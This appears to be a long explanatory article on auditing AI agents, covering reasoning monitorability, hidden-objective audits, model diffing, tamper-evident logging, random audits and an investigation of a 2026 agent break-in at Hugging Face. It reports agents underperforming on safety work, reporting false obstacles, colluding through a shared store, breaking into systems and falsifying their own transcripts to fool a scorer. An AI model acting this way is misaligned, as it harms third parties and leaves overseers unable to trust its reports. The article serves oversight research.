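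In the thyroid cases, a model with 8 billion parameters relied on the patient's sex in at least 19% of its correct answers, and on a field called "query on thyroxine" in at least 24%. Its reasoning almost never listed either as a factor. Bürger and colleagues then inserted the missing fact after the model had reached an answer, keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Both facts must therefore have influenced the answers mostly by changing the reasoning, without being mentioned in it.

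These findings are compatible with METR's. A patient's sex can slightly influence many steps, whereas a hard clue takes several consecutive steps to decipher. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes reliable once a factor needs enough such steps, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis. The experiments covered only factors that may need fewer steps, in harmless tasks and on models of up to 31 billion parameters. If the hypothesis is right, the validator's reasoning would be more likely to reveal an elaborate scheme to raise its score than a simple preference for rules that have raised it before.

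### How much models now do without writing

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), models that read other models' reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Some tests changed something in an agent's environment and checked whether a reader could tell why the agent's behaviour had changed. Longer reasoning was usually more informative. Asking the agent a follow-up question and reading its new reasoning also helped. Investigators could do this after an incident if they had saved the agent's context.

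Models have since become able to do more without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and the equivalent length for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a much larger jump on mathematics problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond 6 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The two tests do not share a scale, but the institute's comparison shows that evidence from 2025 may be too optimistic for current models. Taylor,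 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), conclude from the institute's tests that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

OpenAI reported the same trend in its safety document for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), the company found that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one test, the model shortened its reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline partly to architecture, training methods and the wish to cut computing costs. Developers could therefore reverse some of the decline if they accepted trade-offs such as higher computing costs.

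During real safety research, OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist, so they built matched coding tasks to check. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when a task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as work on capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that in most of the original sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. He also quotes Marcus Williams, who sees no evidence of a strategy and suspects that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse. The comparison showed that the framing was a cause, which readers of the reasoning had not been able to establish, but it did not show the motive.

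Stored reasoning can make a log harder to judge. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when given the full reasoning as well, according to Exame. Nobody has published the number of records or explained the drop in detection. A plausible justification may have misled the monitor, or two models from the same family may share blind spots. The evidence is too limited to overturn OpenAI's earlier finding, but it is a good reason for someone to judge the actions before reading the agent's account of them.

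### Audits of models with hidden objectives

If an agent's reasoning omits an influence, the model's internal activity may still show it. Researchers test whether auditors can use this activity by training a model to have a secret and asking people who don't know the secret to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in ways its designers did not intend. They then trained it to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). One technique from this work makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to conceal something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing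 as the user.

The success shows that concealment can fail, but the evidence comes from one model and four teams, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. In another auditing game that year, teams had to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and outside access alone was not enough to identify them.

AuditBench makes such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or writing programs that pass only the known tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. After each investigation, the agent makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour,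 and the audit succeeds if any guess is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts to complete outside the chat format | 58.0% |

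The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model writes varied prompts. When the auditing agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse using these tools than using chat alone.

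In one case, an internal tool helped an agent find a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues then added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few recognisable features. It showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. With some of the outside tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

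The agent did not always reach the right conclusion from a tool's evidence. For the model that wrote programs to pass only the known tests, the autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a stronger agent might have followed up better. They also caution that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because a behaviour added in one short round of training leaves more concentrated traces than one that develops gradually. By that reasoning, a policy that drifts over months of rewards would be harder to audit.

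### Comparing a model before and after training

Auditors who have a copy of the model from before its behaviour changed can look for what training altered inside it. Researchers call this model diffing. One common tool is the crosscoder, which describes both versions of a model with a single list of features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the tool to narrow changes in training, sets out the basic version. The comparison goes as follows:

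1. Run both versions on the same texts and record their activity at the same layer.
2. Train the crosscoder to convert each pair of recordings into one set of feature strengths, keeping only the strongest, and to rebuild both recordings from it. Each feature has one direction for rebuilding the old model's activity and another for the new model's.
3. Compare the lengths of the two directions for each feature.
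4. Look at the texts that activate the features that differ, and work out what each feature represents.
5. Strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs, and check whether its behaviour changes.

The comparison in the third step uses a ratio:

R = length in old model / (length in old model + length in new model)

A feature that both versions use equally has an R of 0.5. R is near 1 if the feature belongs mainly to the old model and near 0 if training introduced it. Suppose the validator's developers had retrained it on its scores, and a feature for "this step will raise the score" had length 0.2 before and 0.8 afterwards. R would be 0.2, because the feature already existed and training made it much stronger.

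This would not show that the feature caused the validator to write the age rule, because the feature might only accompany the real cause. The last step tests for this. If the validator stops proposing such rules when engineers weaken the feature, and proposes more of them when they strengthen it, the explanation has experimental support. Such interventions can have strong effects. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) cites a case in which removing a single direction from a model's activity reliably bypassed its safety training.

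*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations recorded from their middle layers. It then tests features that seem relevant to differences in behaviour by steering the models with them. Because the two models are unrelated, the comparison identifies differences between them but not the training that produced those differences. Two snapshots of one agent would provide better evidence of the effects of training.

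Minder and colleagues obtained such a result in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They gave a language-model agent the differences in a model's activity before and after extra training on one subject, and asked it to infer the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it did so significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This approach may help people who have lost the training data but kept both versions of the model. However, the traces were easy to read because the training was narrow, which is the reason for the caution about AuditBench.

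A successful comparison shows what differs between the snapshots and, with steering, which difference affects behaviour, but it doesn't identify the rewards that changed the policy. To identify them, an investigator would still need the training records and a way to link those records to the update, such as the influence scores of Hu and colleagues.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Many self-modifying agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, never change the language model they run on, so comparing the model's weights at the start and end of a run would show no difference. Comparing the validator's weights would also show no difference if its only change on Wednesday was a new line in a list of rules.

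Inspecting a model's internals can still be useful here, because the model's activity depends on its prompt and memory as well as its weights. An engineer could run the same model on the same table with the old prompt and then the new one, and compare which features become active. Since the version history already shows the exact text that changed, the comparison would help mainly when the text is long or when a harmless-looking instruction has an unexpected effect. It would not help with a change in ordinary code, such as a rule that deletes rows without calling the model.

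Access is another obstacle, because a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't record the model's internal activity or keep a copy of its weights. It mostly has to question the model from outside. AuditBench suggests that this is a smaller handicap than it seems, provided the questions are varied enough and the old version of the model remains available.

### Looking inside several agents

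Most work on the internals of agents studies a single agent. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), for example, trains probes like those of Zheng and colleagues on an agent's internal activity at successive steps of a task to tell whether the agent is heading for success or failure. It uses a statistical method to limit how often the labels are wrong. A probe like this could show when a run began to go badly, which was hard to infer from text in the failure-attribution benchmarks.

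*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* applies probes and sparse autoencoders to agents that play people in simulated societies. A probe can measure how strongly an agent's internal activity represents a trait, such as its attitude to risk, and researchers can adjust that activity to see how the agent's decisions change. This method is promising for studying groups because researchers could alter one agent and watch how the others respond, much as economists did when they forced one pricing program to cut its price. However, the probe measures only one model's activity as that model produces its next word.

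*Conversable Complexity* (2026) deals with groups more directly. It adds two ways to interpret agents to an existing list of four ways to interpret a model. One covers what agents do and say to each other. The other, which it calls stigmergic, covers the traces that agents leave in a shared environment for others to find. Stigmergic is a term from biology for how insects coordinate through marks such as scent trails.

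The table connects the validator and the cleaner in this way. A complete reading of the validator's internals might show why it wrote the rule, and one of the cleaner's two averages shows why it prefers the median. Neither reading includes the table, so an investigator would have to log the table separately to connect the two.

All nine agents in the sepsis teams ran on the same model, so their weights could not explain why one tested the program and another did not. The difference had to come from their instructions, what each had read, or chance. Because the agents shared a model, researchers could use one list of features for the whole team and check whether a warning from one coder activated the same features in the manager who read it. None of the work described here has traced an influence from one agent's internals, through a message or a shared file, into another's.

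## Measurements of logging systems: coverage, integrity and cost

Every method described so far depends on a log the investigator can trust. A query, a replay or an audit agent can give a wrong answer if the log omits the relevant event or someone has edited it. Researchers have begun to define the requirements a log must meet for an audit and to measure the overhead of meeting them.

### Five conditions for an audit

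In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that, to be usable, an auditor's verdict on what an agent did must identify the action, its context, whether it broke a stated requirement, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part of the verdict depends on a separate condition, and the table applies these conditions to the eight-line log of the validator and the cleaner.

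| Condition | Auditor's question | The eight-line log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Has a line for every action, but not the rows each action changed |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Shows finished steps only, with no retries, refusals or approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Can settle a few requirements and leaves most open |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Names the agent that acted, but not who authorised it |
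| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Has no protection against editing |

A log can record every action without making them all recoverable. For example, if a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the reply, Nian and colleagues count the action as covered but not recoverable.

Lifecycle coverage concerns which stages of a run are logged. In the paper's example, an agent emails information from customer records. The log records the email, but not that a check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent reworded it, or that a person approved the second version. Without those stages, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the check. Nor can an auditor tell whether a log without a retry means that the agent never retried or that the retry wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each stage,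 but treat this as an open problem.

Responsibility often runs along a chain, from a user to an agent to a tool to an outside service. The cleaner's switch to the median doesn't fit a chain, because it depended on both the validator's rule and an unlucky draw by the cleaner. Nian and colleagues propose recovering a network of interactions, rather than a chain, for joint effects like this.

Judging one action is a narrower goal than explaining why a policy changed. The cleaner broke no requirement on Thursday, so an audit could meet all five conditions and find that the cleaner complied without mentioning its averages. Nian and colleagues argue that interpretability doesn't need its own condition because detailed records of each action largely provide it. Their argument holds for the cleaner if the record includes its two averages, but not for a language model.

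### One missing field

Policy checkability covers requirements that a computer can check from the log. Nian and colleagues call these requirements "policies", which differ from the policy an agent learns. A check can find that the system complied, that it broke the requirement, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a requirement depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, no number of entries is enough to tell whether the system complied.

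The action-reward log has four fields: time, agent, action and reward. Suppose the company has three requirements.

| Requirement | Fields needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The validator runs before the cleaner | Time, agent | Complied every night |
| No agent removes held-back rows | Held-back rows before and after each step | Undecidable |
| An engineer approves every new validation rule | Approver, time of approval | Undecidable |

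The reward doesn't show whether an agent removed held-back rows, because 0.90 could mean 900 correct predictions out of 1,000 or 720 out of 800. More nights of the same log would not resolve this, but an extra column with the number of held-back rows would. The count would be 1,000 on Monday and Tuesday and 800 after the validator's step on Wednesday. An engineer could then see that the validator had broken the requirement and why the score rose.

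Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from what it means for a requirement to depend on a field. An investigator can also sometimes find the missing value elsewhere. For example, if the company had kept Wednesday's original table, anyone could apply the rule to it and count the rows. The result is still useful to people who design logs, because it means they have to list the requirements first. It doesn't extend to requirements that call for judgement, such as "do not neglect customers whose age is unknown".

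It is less clear how often real systems lack such fields. Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects with their own tool and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. These findings are only indirect evidence about logging, since a tool's security doesn't determine how much it logs. Only 134 of them were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues also compared 11 earlier proposals and tools, which gives more direct evidence. None met all five conditions, and only two offered any protection against undetected editing. The comparison relies on published descriptions, so it may miss protections that companies have built privately.

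### Linking the records of several agents

Even complete logs can be hard to use when several agents each keep their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents plan and decide in many separate contexts, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Provenance formats help by describing all the records in one vocabulary.

W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a widely used format. It has three basic classes, connected by standard links: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible). In the data-preparation example, Wednesday's table is an entity. The validator's run generated it, the cleaner's run used it, and each run is linked to the agent that carried it out. A reader can follow these links from the cleaner back to the age rule, even though the two agents never exchanged a message.

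*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to agents built on language models. It adds classes for tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses, and connects these to the ordinary steps of the same workflow. Once a developer adds a marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around the language model, the software automatically records inputs, outputs, prompts and model settings.

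The demonstration by Souza and colleagues imitates a metal 3D printing workflow. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next one, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses among them. Because each decision affects the next, one error can spread through the whole printed part. An engineer who finds a strange decision at layer 2 can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the sensors, and list the later layers it affected. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Souza and colleagues did not measure how much the recording slowed the workflow, or how often their queries led engineers to the real cause of an error.

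A provenance link shows that a process used some data, but not that the data affected the result. An explanation of Thursday's choice also has to include the cleaner's averages. If the developers record the averages as an entity, the graph connects the age rule to Thursday's choice through the table, the score and the averages. If they record only the files, the path stops at the score.

PROV-AGENT can represent the versions of models and tools, but its first implementation records only an agent's name and identifier. If a validator edited its own code, the graph would show the same agent before and after the edit.

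### A hash chain by hand

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character should give an unrelated fingerprint, and it should be practically impossible to find a second text with the same one. The recorders described here use a function called SHA-256, but a toy function is enough to show how a chain works. Let an entry's fingerprint be the last two digits of

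7 × (previous fingerprint + score in hundredths)

and let the first entry use 0 as the previous fingerprint. The chain for the four nights takes three steps:

1. Calculate the first fingerprint. Monday's score is 82 hundredths, and 7 × 82 = 574, so the fingerprint is 74.
2. Build each later fingerprint on the one before. Tuesday gives 7 × (74 + 85) = 1,113, so its fingerprint is 13. Wednesday's is 21 and Thursday's is 77.
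3. To check the log, recalculate every fingerprint and compare it with the stored one.

If someone changes Tuesday's score to 0.95, the auditor calculates 7 × (74 + 95) = 1,183 and keeps the last two digits, 83, which don't match the 13 in the log. To hide the change, the forger would also have to replace the later fingerprints.

Suppose Wednesday's entry never reached the log. Thursday's entry then follows Tuesday's, and 7 × (13 + 90) = 721 gives it the fingerprint 21. The log contains the fingerprints 74, 13 and 21 and passes every check. The company knows the job runs daily, so an auditor might notice the missing night, but nobody would notice a missing entry for a new validation rule, because the validator can add one at any time or not at all.

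Completeness therefore has to come from the design of the system. Designers usually send every action through one gateway that records it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder because it does not record actions that bypass the gateway. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make a bypass harder but still possible.

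A chain also protects false or misleading entries as well as true ones. It would preserve Wednesday's 0.90 perfectly.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

Anyone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain. If they change Tuesday's score to 0.95, the new fingerprints are 74, 83, 11 and 07, which are consistent with one another.

A digital signature makes it harder to rewrite a log undetected. The recorder signs entries or batches with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider who rewrites the log can't sign the new version. But a signature is little protection when the company that holds the secret key has a reason to change the log, because it can sign the new version itself.

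An outside witness can expose a rebuilt chain that ends in 07 if the company gave it Thursday's fingerprint, 77, on Thursday. The witness doesn't need to see the log. Having a witness also stops the company from showing each auditor a different, internally consistent history. An intruder can still rewrite entries made after the last fingerprint the witness received. If the company loses the log, the fingerprint proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

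Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several kinds of witness. A timestamping authority certifies that a fingerprint existed at a certain time. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can only add to. Both are cheap, but the parties to a dispute must have agreed beforehand to trust whoever runs them. A public blockchain doesn't require that agreement. A hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for audits inside one company, and would be enough for the two data-preparation agents. A blockchain is most justified when agents work together across organisations that don't trust each other's records.

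### What protection costs

Agent Flight Recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action: what the agent proposed, which automatic checks it passed, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the agent had read, which versions of its code were in use, and which other agent had asked for the action. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning differs between providers and may contain private material.

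The recorder also groups entries into batches. It combines the fingerprints in each batch in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents the whole batch. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets an auditor confirm that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 using about seven other fingerprints, without seeing the other 99 entries. Each batch's fingerprint is linked to the previous one and sent to the blockchain.

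Bindschaedler and colleagues added these features one at a time and measured each version on 10,000 artificial events. They also tampered with the log at ten positions. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| Version | Median time per entry | Bytes per entry | Edits and deletions detected | Second history detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight kinds of information | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
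| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With batches | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With a blockchain witness | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full version took about 48 µs in total. The paper gives this as the added time, but plain logging already took 20.3 µs, so the increase is about 27 µs. About one entry in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 ms, because the recorder was closing and signing a batch. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full version added about 14 µs.

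The hash chain alone missed one position in ten, the last entry, because no later entry depends on it. The perfect scores further down the table mainly show that the code works, because Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the attacks that the design is meant to catch, and the mathematics guarantees that correct code will catch them.

A witness is affordable if the company uses a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum. Sending a fingerprint for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events there, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an intruder could then rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the log. Sending a fingerprint for every ten events would cut this to about ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23. Actual costs vary with fees.

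Separate fields also made the records much easier to search. A keyword search of the plain log for one particular safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was right. A search by field returned only the right one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the questions themselves. Their comparison was with a basic text log, so a mature logging product might have done better.

Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, which intercepts each tool call an agent makes, scans it for danger, and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. It also signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Its median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, about 170 times as long as Agent Flight Recorder takes to write an entry. Either delay would be negligible for most agents, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and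 wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

So overhead is no longer a good reason to leave a record unprotected. Deciding what to record is harder, particularly for agents that learn. The cleaner updates its averages without making a tool call, so Aegis would not record the update, and none of the eight kinds of information in Agent Flight Recorder covers an agent's learned state. A self-modification would appear as a new fingerprint for the agent's code. The fingerprint proves that the code changed, but an investigator can see what changed only if the company also kept both versions.

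### When the log is gone

Records also disappear by accident, as when someone pastes an agent's output into a report without the information about its origin. Nian and colleagues describe a partial remedy called implicit execution tracing. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can scan the finished text for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote each part.

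In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. In another test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, attribution by agent fell to 21–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. Guessing one agent at random would be right about 17–25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, so the measure is probably stricter than naming one agent, but the result is still too weak to establish which agent was responsible.

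The company has to install this method before anything goes wrong, and the method recovers only authorship and the order of the passages. It can't recover a deleted reward or an action that left no text. If the validator and a reporting agent had written Wednesday's summary together, an auditor might learn which of them wrote the sentence about missing ages, but not which rows the rule removed.

Nian and colleagues' evidence for all three parts of their case comes from tools they built themselves: the scanner, Aegis and the tracing method. They have not yet combined these tools in a complete audit of one system.

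### A proposal to log the reinforcement itself

Most recorders store the reward as one more output, if they store it at all. Reilly (2026), in *Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes building the record around the reward. The document is an individual draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

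Each record would contain fingerprints of the situation and the agent's output, the type of behaviour, the consequence, and the signed identity of whoever delivered it. The consequence could be a reward, a user's rating or a saved memory of a successful strategy. A hash chain would link the records. If someone copied an agent or restored it from a backup, the new chain would have to point to the old one to preserve the agent's lineage. The operator would also declare in advance who may reward the agent, for what and how often, so that an auditor could compare the declaration with what happened.

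Reilly writes that recording behaviour together with its consequences gives a causal account of why behaviour changed. The cleaner's misleading log is a counterexample. The draft does include a field that would help, which records whether each consequence depended on the behaviour and has a category for rewards that merely arrived at the same time. Wednesday's 0.90 belongs in that category, because the cleaner would have received it whichever method it chose. But filling in the field correctly requires knowing this when the reward arrives. The program that calculates the score doesn't have this information, and getting it would require the kind of intervention that a log was supposed to make unnecessary.

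### Random audits when agents can hide evidence

A company with millions of log entries can't examine them all, so it may check a random sample and penalise violations. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analyse an economic model of this strategy in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). In the model, according to Market Business News, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect, and the agent can take an unauthorised action and spend effort hiding it.

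More frequent audits deter some violations in this model, but agents that still break the rules have more reason to conceal what they did. A company that catches fewer violators after increasing its audits can't conclude that there are fewer of them. Rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions:

- Evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't find out before it acts whether it will be audited.
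- The provider can make the penalty in the agent's objective large enough.

A simpler calculation than Gans and Holden's shows how the penalty needed to deter a violation depends on whether evidence survives. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to the agent and the company audits 5% of actions. If an audit always finds the evidence, any penalty above 20 makes the violation a loss on average. If the agent can hide the evidence nine times in ten, the penalty has to exceed 200, and if it can always hide the evidence, no penalty is large enough.

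Gans and Holden also consider an agent that has an impossible task and earns credit only for completing it. If the worst penalty for being caught is losing that credit, the agent has little to lose by breaking a rule. Giving it credit for stopping and reporting the problem gives it something to lose. These predictions apply to agents that weigh gains against penalties, and nobody has tested them in a company's systems. An agent may also break a rule without weighing either.

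Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, examine what happens when the audit decision leaks. They simulated an agent that knew in advance which fifth of its runs the company would audit. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of all runs, and the audits put the rate at 0%. In general, the estimate is too low by

(1 − share audited) × (violation rate when unaudited − violation rate when audited)

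Zhu and colleagues prove that auditing more often does not make the estimate valid again. Their evidence about real agents is more limited. GPT-4.1 mini held back when someone planted an instruction to do so whenever a particular audit notice appeared, but vaguer instructions had no effect. A good log offers a simple defence because it lets the company choose which actions to audit after the agent has completed them and can no longer adjust them.

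Tests in 2026 found that agents could alter records they had write access to, although *Truthgate* (2026) reports one pilot of 40 runs in which the model never noticed the opportunity. *Truthgate* recommends that reviewers judge an agent by a signed record it cannot change, rather than by logs it writes itself. For the company in the example, the software around the validator should therefore record each new rule, and the validator should not have permission to edit the file.

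*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another theoretical model, also supports keeping the record out of agents' reach. Its agents do not learn, and the paper notes that this matters because learning agents that watched others break rules for days without consequence would come to expect less detection. The threat of an audit would then lose its deterrent effect unless some audits visibly caught someone.

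## A real investigation: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a program through one specified security flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in a software store they all used. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

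In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out from the records what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. This is roughly a level 2 record with the reasoning added. It included no action probabilities, model snapshots or internal activity.

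Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its records covered what the agents did on its systems, but only OpenAI had records of their reasoning. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the account on that service and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

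### How complete the records were

The investigators made three two-day visits to OpenAI. After the first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, and about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. On the second visit, they tested whether the transcripts were enough by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of these. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, so most of the attack was missing from the transcripts.

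For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all the agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and another six only to the agent. They conclude that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A result of 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%.

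They could make this check only because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. A company with a single log can't measure what is missing from it this way.

On their third visit, the investigators learned from the extra transcripts that PHASEONE, a word that appears all over the board, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They had thought it referred to a phase of some project. Until that visit, they also hadn't known that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

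Some gaps remained in the record. An agent's working environment sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of its transcript and its memory of it. One agent noticed messages on the board that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts ended early. Some agents also communicated through other channels, which the investigators believe carried only a small share of the traffic.

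### Putting the events in order

The transcripts included approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. Without those times, the investigators couldn't tell whether an agent had invented a technique or copied it from another. They therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 20 entries later, 10:10, the fifth of those entries would be assigned the time 10:02:30.

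To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Wijk and colleagues point out that the test over-represents stretches of transcript where known times are close together. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

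The results agree well with the timeline in OpenAI's report. The investigators put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on July 10, and OpenAI puts it at 9:41. The investigators put the first commands that agents ran on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on July 11, and OpenAI puts them at 16:07. The two timelines are not fully independent, because the investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. The reports also differ on how many credentials the agent found, with two in one report and 14 in the other.

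A timing error of a few minutes can matter when ideas spread quickly. At least three agents seem to have falsified a command's output before the agent whose method became popular did. The investigators can't say why the earlier methods didn't catch on, and they acknowledge that their reconstructed times may be wrong.

### Records that did not show the true action

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI ran no such check, but many agents put effort into deceiving the scorer they expected. Some found ways to interfere with the software that carried out their commands, so that an agent could appear to run one command while a different one ran, or while nothing ran at all.

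In one transcript, an agent runs a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. At least 96 transcripts, a little over 7%, contain false entries like this. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to recognise. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they can't rule them out because a successful forgery would be hard to notice. An earlier search for deception missed all the falsified entries, and the later search missed at least one known case.

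This was a self-modification, and like the validator's age rule, it changed what later log entries meant. A hash chain would have preserved the false output too. But each transcript contained the steps the agent took to set up the deception, so a careful reader could find where its record became unreliable.

OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI. Both could be true if agents falsified the output before the system recorded it, because the stored log would then contain something false without anyone having altered it. OpenAI may also keep separate logs for its monitors. Neither report settles the question, which matters to anyone who relies on those monitors.

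### AI analysts

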